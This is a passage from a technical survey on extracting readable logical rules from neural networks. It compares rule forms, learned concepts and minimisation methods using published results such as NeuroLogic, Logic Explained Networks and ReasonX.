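NeuroLogic's conjunctions are much shorter at similar fidelity. The comparison is fair only if the lengths include the bounds that ground each hidden predicate, since a single atom about a hidden unit can stand for a whole tree of bounds on features. Hidden units also aren't always a better vocabulary. In the "exclusive or" data, each class consists of two quarters of a square, so four conjunctions of two bounds on the features would describe both classes exactly, but NeuroLogic used more than ten conjunctions with nearly seven atoms each.

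Geng and colleagues also applied the method to DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, which had to label Twitter posts as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules over the first layer were 38.9 percent accurate, and accuracy rose with every layer. In the sixth layer, 114 conjunctions averaging just under five atoms each reached 80.58 percent, compared with 80.59 percent for the model itself.

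That is a short description of such a large model, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the rules can be as accurate as the model and still give different answers. If the two made their mistakes on entirely different posts, they would agree on only 61 percent of all posts. Second, the sixth layer is the last, so the model has already done nearly all of its work by then. The rules may be close to the useless explanation in which the output is used to explain itself, so most of the explanation would have to come from the grounding.

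Geng and colleagues linked the rules to words by masking one word at a time and checking whether an active conjunction became false. For sadness, the rules over early layers depended mostly on words like "the", "i" and "of", and those over the last layers on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". When used to detect sad posts, the words they found had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. This is a clear improvement, but 0.499 is low given that the rules themselves work about as well as the model. Much of what the hidden predicates respond to seems to be lost when keywords replace them, although an F1 score for one emotion isn't directly comparable with accuracy over all four.

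A similar loss occurred with images. For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, rules over hidden predicates had a test accuracy of 89.38 percent, compared with 97.64 percent for the network. When Geng and colleagues replaced each hidden predicate with a readable test that counts how many bright pixels match a template, accuracy fell to 83.44 percent. The rules were also long, averaging 1,636.5 conjunctions per digit.

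### Named concepts for single units

Grounding works better if a unit's description can be a formula, not just one name. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, start with images in which people have marked where concepts such as water or the color blue appear. For each unit, they look for the formula whose region best matches the region where the unit is highly active. A formula can join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", as in "(water or river) and not blue". The search keeps the best formulas of each length and extends them one concept at a time.

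They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. In the running example, x₁ ≥ 0.5 and h ≥ 1 share 3/8 of the square and together cover 5/8, so the IoU is 0.6.

For a network that recognizes scenes, describing each unit with a formula of up to ten concepts instead of a single concept raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, an increase of 68 percent. Formulas longer than that added little. An IoU of 0.099 is still a poor match, since a description with equal precision and recall would need only 0.18 of each to reach it. Someone who relies on such descriptions to read a rule about hidden units will often be wrong about when the rule's atoms are true.

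An explanation that uses few hidden predicates can still be long once those predicates are defined. For example, a conjunction of three hidden predicates, each defined using ten concepts, contains 30 concepts.

### Networks built on concepts

Another approach is to choose the concepts first and make the network use them. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) requires every input to be a concept that people understand, with a value between 0 and 1. For images, another network first predicts the concepts, and the logic explained network predicts the class from them. A logic explained network can also imitate an existing classifier.

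In the version that gave the best explanations overall, training penalizes large weights on the inputs. Halfway through, it removes every concept whose weights are small compared with those of the strongest concept. After training, each example provides a conjunction that records which of the remaining concepts are true and which are false, and "or" joins the conjunctions for a class. The table gives results for this version, and for decision trees with at most five levels:

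| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Terms in rule | Terms in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 80.0% | 71.8% | 88.4% | 15.8 | 66.6 |
| Electoral democracy | 90.4% | 88.2% | 94.7% | 9.1 | 30.2 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 80.5 | 47.5 |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 14.7 | 45.9 |

The rules were shorter than the trees on three of the four tasks. Both used the same concepts, so the difference comes from the form of the rules and how the method extracts them.

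In the digit task, well-chosen concepts make a short rule possible. A formula that decides from pixels whether a handwritten number is even would be very long. With the ten digits as concepts, one of the extracted rules is "not one, not three, not five, not seven and not nine". Simple conjunctions are enough because the concepts fit the question so well. But the average rule had 80.5 terms where five would do, so choosing the right concepts doesn't ensure that a method finds the short formula.

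The digit rule also doesn't explain the difficult part of the task, the step from pixels to digits, which takes place in a separate network. If that network mistakes a 7 for a 4, the explanation for the answer "even" is that the image shows no odd digit. This explanation is logically correct but doesn't help find the error.

For patients in intensive care, most of the concepts, such as whether a patient is old or has had a stroke, come directly from the records. The rules were still 8 percentage points less accurate than the network. Clear concepts make a rule easier to understand, but they don't ensure that a short rule is sufficient.

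### Learned thresholds

When the features are numbers with familiar meanings, a method can also learn where to divide them. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, train networks whose units behave like "and" in one layer and like "or" in the next. These need inputs that are true or false, so for a feature x the network learns constants t and computes

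tanh((x − t) / T).

The result is close to 1 when x is well above t and close to −1 when x is well below t. Training gradually reduces T, which makes the change at t sharper. After training, the expression represents the bound x > t. Baugh and colleagues call such bounds invented predicates because the network has to learn them itself. Each bound keeps the name of its feature, so readers don't have to guess what it means. For a forest cover data set, Baugh and colleagues instead used small neural networks to invent predicates, and they note that such predicates are not inherently interpretable.

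Before translation into rules, these networks had the best F1 score on 7 of 10 data sets, compared with other standard methods. Translation can lower the score because an "and" unit is really a linear constraint on its inputs. One of their examples has five inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and is true when

−6x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃ + 2x₄ − 6x₅ > 12.

The usual translation turns every weight into a condition, which gives "x₄ is true and the other four are false". But the unit is also true when all five inputs are false. An exact translation needs three conjunctions of four atoms each. In all of them x₁ and x₅ are false, and each leaves out a different one of the three inputs with small weights. Baugh and colleagues split units in this way automatically, and the resulting rules perform much more like the original network. The exact translation is again longer, with 12 atoms replacing one linear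 constraint with five weights. So even after learning new variables, we still have to choose between bounds and linear constraints for the invented predicates.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design that builds networks from "and", "or" and "not" operations and learns if-then rules for tables of medical and industrial data. In both designs, the rules describe a network built to be translated into rules. They can't explain the decisions of an ordinary trained network unless the new network learns to imitate it.

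### When a label is wrong

Concepts make an explanation shorter and easier to apply, but only if the labels are right. For ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, Geng and colleagues present the rule that an image with a nose, ears and legs shows an English springer, a breed of dog. The rule holds for all 892 springer images that they checked, so its recall on those images is 100%. But the images come from ImageNet, which includes over a hundred other dog breeds that also have noses, ears and legs, and a reader who took the rule literally would call those dogs springers too. The hidden predicates may well respond to details that are specific to springers, but the labels "nose", "ears" and "legs" leave those details out.

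Another rule identifies garbage trucks by their tires, body and head. Geng and colleagues illustrate "truck body" with hidden predicate 1196, but elsewhere they say this predicate responds to a truck's surroundings, such as the road and the buildings beside it. One of these may be a misprint. The difference matters because a network that recognizes trucks by the road would probably fail on a truck in a field, and a reader couldn't tell that from the rule.

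Labels from people can also be unreliable. Ciravegna and colleagues used bird photographs with noisy annotations, so they gave every image of a species the attributes that at least half of that species' images had. A photograph of an albatross taken from behind may then be labeled as showing a hooked bill. A network trained on such labels could learn to recognize typical albatrosses and predict "hooked bill" from that, in which case the rule "hooked bill, therefore albatross" would reverse the order of the network's inference.

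Of their rules for the black-footed albatross, one requires a solid tail pattern and another requires that the pattern not be solid. The two rules describe different versions of the network, so both could be faithful. But readers who saw only one would probably take it as a fact about the bird.

A wrong label is in one way worse than a long formula, because people are less likely to notice the errors it causes. In the running example, suppose someone labels the predicate h ≥ 1 "x₁ is high", because it agrees with x₁ ≥ 0.5 on three quarters of the square. The explanation becomes "yes, because x₁ is high", which is easy to apply but gives the wrong answer for a quarter of all inputs. People who make a mistake adding x₁ + x₂ can check their sum, but those who rely on the label have nothing to check it against, and they have little reason to suspect it because it is so easy to use.

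However, this is a prediction, not a result from an experiment with readers. Ciravegna and colleagues estimate how hard a rule is for people by counting its terms, so "hooked bill" counts the same as any other atom. A formula with thousands of coefficients is not a real alternative, because nobody would read it. For images and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing, explanations probably need some kind of concept, and the choice of concepts matters more than whether a rule or a tree combines them. For tables of medical or financial data, the features already have meanings that people can check, so new variables help less and the form of the predicate matters more.

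Precision and recall can measure how good a label is, just as they can for an explanation. The label "x₁ is high" has a precision and recall of 0.75 each as a description of h ≥ 1. If labels came with these figures, readers could at least see which atoms to distrust.

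## Can a form between bounds and full linear constraints ease the trade-off?

A bound restricts one feature, while a full linear constraint can give every feature its own weight. Some intermediate forms limit the number of features in a constraint, and others limit the weights it can use. All of them let a high value of one feature make up for a low value of another, and they leave the reader less to calculate than a full linear constraint does.

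### Constraints on two features

Program analysis tools, which work out what values a program's variables can take, often describe those values with octagons. An octagon is a conjunction of constraints that each involve at most two variables, with coefficients of 1 or −1:

±x ± y ≤ c

In two dimensions, such a region has at most eight sides. To check a constraint, a reader adds or subtracts two numbers and compares the result with a constant.

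The "yes" region of the running example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, is an octagon because the network weighs both features equally. If the network instead answered "yes" when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, an octagon could not match the slope of that boundary, but it could come fairly close. The constraints x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 add up to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, so they are sufficient for "yes", and they cover 75 percent of the region. The best single box, x₁ ≥ 0.625 and x₂ ≥ 0.25, covers 56 percent.

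Octagons do worse when three or more features trade off against one another. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, with each feature between 0 and 1, an octagon can require every pair of features to add up to at least 4/3. This guarantees a "yes" and covers 44 percent of the region that the full constraint covers, twice as much as the best box.

Equal coefficients also make most sense for quantities in the same unit, such as the speeds of two aircraft. If an octagon adds a patient's age to their cholesterol level, one year counts as much as one milligram per decilitre. Rescaling the features can fix this, but the reader then has to convert every value. An octagon over n features can have up to 2n² constraints. The heart attack network has 13 features and so 338 possible constraints, most of which a readable explanation would have to leave out.

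### Counts and scores

An m-of-n test holds when at least m of n conditions are true. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN uses these tests in its trees. The test is an "and" when m = n and an "or" when m = 1. For values of m in between, a true condition can make up for a false one.

In the running example, an m-of-n test can count how many of six lower bounds hold, with bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on each of x₁ and x₂. When at least four hold, the network always answers "yes", and this test covers 75 percent of the "yes" region. Requiring only three covers the whole region but lowers precision to 0.8. The best three boxes also cover 75 percent with six bounds, so counting saves nothing here. Counting saves much more when many conditions can replace one another. For example, "at least 6 of 11 features are true" is a single m-of-n test, but expressing it without counting takes 462 rules.

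Every condition in an m-of-n test counts equally. A score lets conditions count differently by giving each one a small whole number of points and comparing the total with a threshold. For example, a patient might get two points for a previous heart attack, one for being 50 or over and one for a cholesterol level of at least 240, with a total of two or more meaning high risk. Most people could add that up in their heads and see that a previous heart attack is enough by itself, while the other two conditions are enough only together.

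A score is still a single linear constraint on its conditions, so no choice of points can express "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", which takes at least two linear constraints. A score built from bounds also ignores how far a value is past its bound, so in the medical example, patients aged 51 and 90 get the same point.

### Trees with sparse linear tests

An oblique tree is sparse when each of its tests gives most variables a weight of 0. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) used such trees to study the hidden units of image classifiers. They kept the network up to one hidden layer and trained a tree to replace the remaining layers.

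Their training method, Tree Alternating Optimization, minimises the number of classification errors plus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute weights. It starts with a complete tree of fixed depth and random weights, then repeats these steps, working from the bottom of the tree to the top:

1. Give each leaf the most common class among the training examples that reach it.
2. At each test, find out for every example that arrives whether the left or the right branch would currently classify it better.
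3. Fit a linear classifier, with the penalty on its weights, that sends the examples to their better branches.

The penalty pushes many weights to exactly 0. A test whose weights are all 0 is unnecessary, so the method removes it. Standard tree learners never revise a test after choosing it, whereas this method revisits every test many times.

Hada and colleagues applied it to VGG16, a deep network that they had adapted to recognise 16 kinds of animals, vehicles and other things. The trees used the 8,192 units in its last convolutional layer:

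| Classifier for the 8,192 units | Nodes | Units used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own final layers | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |
| Tree of bounds (CART) | 1,381 | 619 | 21.2% |

Linear tests work much better than bounds here. The tree of bounds has 35 times as many nodes as the middle oblique tree and makes well over twice as many errors. On MNIST, an oblique tree with 27 nodes had an error of 1.67 percent, compared with 0.61 percent for the network whose units it used. A tree trained by the same method directly on pixels needed 75 nodes to reach 5.69 percent, so the network's units are much better inputs for the tree's tests than the pixels are.

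A tree with few weights can be accurate only when its variables already correspond to something relevant to the classes. In a control experiment, Hada and colleagues mixed the 8,192 units by a rotation, which loses no information. Without the sparsity penalty, the tree's error stayed the same, because linear tests can undo the mixing. When they forced the tree to use few variables, its error rose to 11.3 percent.

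#### Tests on the network itself

A tree can be accurate without showing how the network works, especially since these trees learned from the true labels instead of the network's outputs. Hada and colleagues argue that this makes little difference because the network was almost always right on the training images. But training on the true labels does not teach the tree to reproduce the network's mistakes on new images.

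Their best evidence therefore comes from changing the network. The units are ReLUs, so their outputs are never negative, and the constants in the tree's tests are close to 0. If a test sends an input right when its weighted sum is at least 0, setting every unit with a negative weight to 0 sends all inputs right. Doing this along a whole path sends every image to the same leaf. (They also raise some of the remaining units slightly, to keep the sum away from 0.)

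They made these changes in VGG16 and let its own final layers classify the result. About 200 of the 8,192 units were critical to each change. They could make the network assign almost every image to any one of the 16 classes. They could also generally stop it from choosing a particular class, though this worked better for some classes than for others. When they switched off every unit that the 39-node tree doesn't use, the network classified images about as well as before. The network clearly relies on units that the tree uses, but this doesn't prove that it combines them in the same way.

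The smallest tree also suggests a weakness in the network. It has one leaf for each class, and its branches seem to group classes by background. Container ships and speedboats are near killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs, while goldfish, which appear in bowls in the training images, have their own branch. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road, but they didn't test this.

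These trees are small enough to draw, but their tests have too many weights to apply by hand. The smallest tree has 15 tests that use 408 units between them, so the average test has at least 27 weights. For the 39-node tree, the average is at least 72. The units also have no names, and Hada and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no systematic understanding of what such units represent.

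### Shortening a formula afterwards

Another approach, which Labbaf and colleagues call Reduce, is to compute a full explanation first and then remove as much of it as possible. If some of the explanation's terms already rule out every input of another class, Reduce can drop the rest. A quick version accepts whatever smaller set of terms the solver returns, while full minimisation continues until it can't remove any more terms.

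Removing a term from a conjunction can only make the region larger, and the solver checks that the class is still guaranteed. The explanation therefore becomes shorter without losing precision or recall. The cost is computing time, as the averages for the heart attack network show:

| Variant | Terms before | Terms after full minimisation | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 51.0 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 16.77 |
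| Mid | 51.0 | 4.6 | 0.04 | 11.80 |
| Weak | 51.0 | 6.4 | 0.04 | 7.95 |
| Weaker | 198.2 | 25.9 | 0.04 | 7.14 |

The quick version is much less effective, reducing the strong variant only to 44.6 terms, in 0.83 seconds. On the obesity and MNIST networks, full minimisation did not finish within the two-hour limit for 50 explanations, whichever variant it started from.

For the heart attack network, the minimised explanations in the strong, mid and weak variants have fewer terms than the interval explanations, which averaged 9.3. But a term can be a weighted sum of 13 features, so checking 3.8 terms can take about 49 multiplications and nearly as many additions. This is far less work than the 663 multiplications for the original formulas, but still a lot to do by hand.

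The order of removal can also affect the result. Suppose an explanation in the running example consists of x₁ ≥ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. If the linear constraint is removed first, both bounds have to stay, and the explanation covers half of the "yes" region. If the bounds are removed first, the linear constraint remains and covers all of it. Both results are minimal, but only the linear constraint shows how the network works.

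### Relating one pair of features

Labbaf and colleagues also have a strategy called Capture, which relates a few chosen features, typically a pair, while every other feature starts at its original value. In a small example with x₃ = 1, their general method gives

2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7 and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.

Capture gives x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, with x₃ = 1. These constraints happen to form an octagon and are easier to read than the longer formula, but they hide the effect of x₃. In the longer formula, raising x₃ from 1 to 3 lowers the requirement on x₁ from 3 to 2.

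Capture and full minimisation work well together. On the heart attack network, the combination averaged 9.4 terms and took 2.52 seconds. Labbaf and colleagues' general explanations, minimised and then restricted to the same pairs of features, averaged 17.4 terms and took 7.94 seconds. For the three pairs they compared, the Capture explanation covered strictly more of the slice in 65 to 89 percent of cases and never strictly less. Minimisation must also have freed some of the 11 features outside the pair, since fixing all of them would take 11 terms.

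Capturing all 78 pairs of the 13 features would be tedious, and reading the results together could be misleading. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, and the input is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). With any one feature fixed at 0.9, the other two must add up to at least 1.1. At (0.55, 0.55, 0.55), every pair adds up to 1.1, so a reader might expect a "yes". But all three add up to only 1.65, and the network outputs "no". Each statement about a pair is correct only while the remaining feature keeps its original value. An octagon avoids this mistake by requiring every pair to add up to at least 4/3, which ensures that all three add up to at least 2.

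### Searching for the best compromises

With all these forms, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. One response is to compute several good compromises and let the user choose. An explanation is Pareto-optimal if no other explanation is better on either accuracy or simplicity and at least as good on the other. A 2021 method by Torfah and colleagues uses a constraint solver to find the full set of Pareto-optimal explanations, but it often takes too long. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method with a weaker guarantee.

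Both methods use the same two scores. Accuracy is the explanation's fidelity to the model on a sample of inputs. Explainability depends on the number of tests and on how much the user likes the features in them. If a tree may have up to B tests and uses m of them, with user-chosen weights w₁ to wₘ, its explainability is

(B − m)(W + 1) + w₁ + … + wₘ,

where W is the highest weight of any available feature.

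One of the benchmarks predicts whether an aircraft's perception system will work correctly on a runway. The weights are 1 for cloud type, 4 for time of day and 3 for starting position. With a budget of five tests, a tree that tests only the time of day would score 4 × 5 + 4 = 24. A tree that tests only the clouds scores 21, but a larger tree that tests time and position scores 22. The formula therefore doesn't quite put size first and consider the features only among trees of equal size, as Joshi and colleagues say it does.

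#### The local guarantee

The newer method has two phases. First, a randomised search builds many trees and keeps the best compromises. Then, for each of these, a SAT solver looks within a limited distance on both scores for a tree that is better on one and no worse on the other. If the solver finds such a tree, the new tree replaces the old one and the check starts again. If it proves that none exists, the current tree is locally Pareto-optimal.

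Joshi and colleagues gave each method 20 minutes per benchmark. On the two main benchmarks where the 2021 method finished, the randomised search alone found 8 of the 12 Pareto-optimal points. On the aircraft benchmark, the solver then raised one tree's accuracy from 0.916 to 0.918 at the same explainability. On two larger benchmarks, the 2021 method found nothing in time, while the new method returned at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal.

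The guarantee is quite narrow because the solver considered only trees that classified up to ten more sampled inputs correctly. A tree that did much better could still exist. The scores also come from samples of roughly 430 to 590 inputs, so the improvement of 0.002 in the aircraft benchmark amounts to a single input. The statistical guarantee is that, with 90 percent confidence, an accuracy score is within 25 percentage points of the true value. The real error is probably much smaller, because the calculation has to allow for every possible tree, but the guarantee is too loose to show which of two close scores is better.

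The models were small too. The neural networks had four hidden layers of seven units, and the aircraft model was itself a decision tree. The explanations for the neural network benchmarks could have at most five tests, and each numerical feature was divided into just three ranges.

#### Who sets the score

The user or designer decides what counts as explainable, and no reader has to confirm it. In the three main neural network benchmarks, every feature has a weight of 3, so the score is 4B − m, which just counts the tests. The method can use any score that a solver can express. This makes the designer's assumptions explicit, but they may still be wrong.

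This matters when the choice includes different kinds of atoms. For the running example, a tree with one bound has a fidelity of 75 percent, a tree with three bounds has 87.5 percent, and a single linear constraint has 100 percent. If a linear constraint counts as one bound, it is the only Pareto-optimal choice. If it counts as four bounds, all three are Pareto-optimal. The algorithm can't determine how many bounds a linear constraint should count as, so that number would have to come from experiments on how people read bounds and linear constraints.

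### Linear constraints as questions

Some of the linear constraints can come from the user instead of the explanation. ReasonX, a tool by State and colleagues, lets users apply their own constraints to a decision tree. The tree can be the model itself or a surrogate for a network, and its tests can be bounds or linear constraints. Since each path is a conjunction of tests, the tool can add the user's constraints to it and use a solver to discard the paths that contradict them.

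Suppose a decision tree has one test, which gives class 0 when x₁ + x₂ < 5 and class 1 otherwise. For the input (2, 2), a user can ask what would lead to class 1 if x₁ had to stay the same. The tool returns x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 3. If the user also asks for the smallest change, it returns x₂ = 3. If a retrained model has a threshold of 6, the user can ask for changes that work under both models and gets x₂ ≥ 4. Each answer is a set of linear constraints, so the user can build the next question on it.

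Users can also add constraints that express background knowledge, such as that a person's age doesn't decrease, that their birthplace stays the same, or that two currencies have a given exchange rate. These constraints are easier to understand than the linear constraints from a solver's proof, because the user already knows what they mean. Fixing some features simplifies the answer. For example, if x₁ is fixed at 2, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5 becomes x₂ ≥ 3.

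When the tree is a surrogate, its errors affect the suggested changes. The small tree for the running example outputs "yes" when x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.25, or when x₁ < 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.75. For someone at (0.4, 0.2), the tree's nearest "yes" is (0.5, 0.25), but those features add up to only 0.75, so the network still outputs "no". The smallest change ends at the edge of the tree's "yes" region, where the tree is often wrong. ReasonX can catch this by running the original model on the suggested point. For a region, it samples 10,000 points and reports how often the model's output matches the tree's.

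State and colleagues tested ReasonX on income data, using a tree with at most three levels that matched 92.1 percent of a boosted tree ensemble's outputs. They compared it with DiCE, which searches for altered inputs that receive a different class. The changes ReasonX found totalled 0.065 on average, measured on rescaled features, compared with 0.82 to 1.04 for DiCE. But ReasonX found an answer for only 96 percent of the inputs, while DiCE always found one. The ReasonX changes are small partly because it uses the tree as a surrogate, and a change that alters the tree's class can be too small to alter the ensemble's.

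When both methods were required to reach a confidence of 0.95, a ReasonX rule had an average precision of 0.979 and covered 69 percent of inputs on average, while a rule from Anchors had a precision of 0.930 and covered 17 percent. However, ReasonX produced a rule for only 70 percent of the inputs, and its averages leave out the rest, which may well have been the harder cases.

The current interface is for developers, who write the constraints in Python. State and colleagues say user studies are still needed to find out how experts and lay people perceive the tool and how easily they can express their knowledge as constraints.
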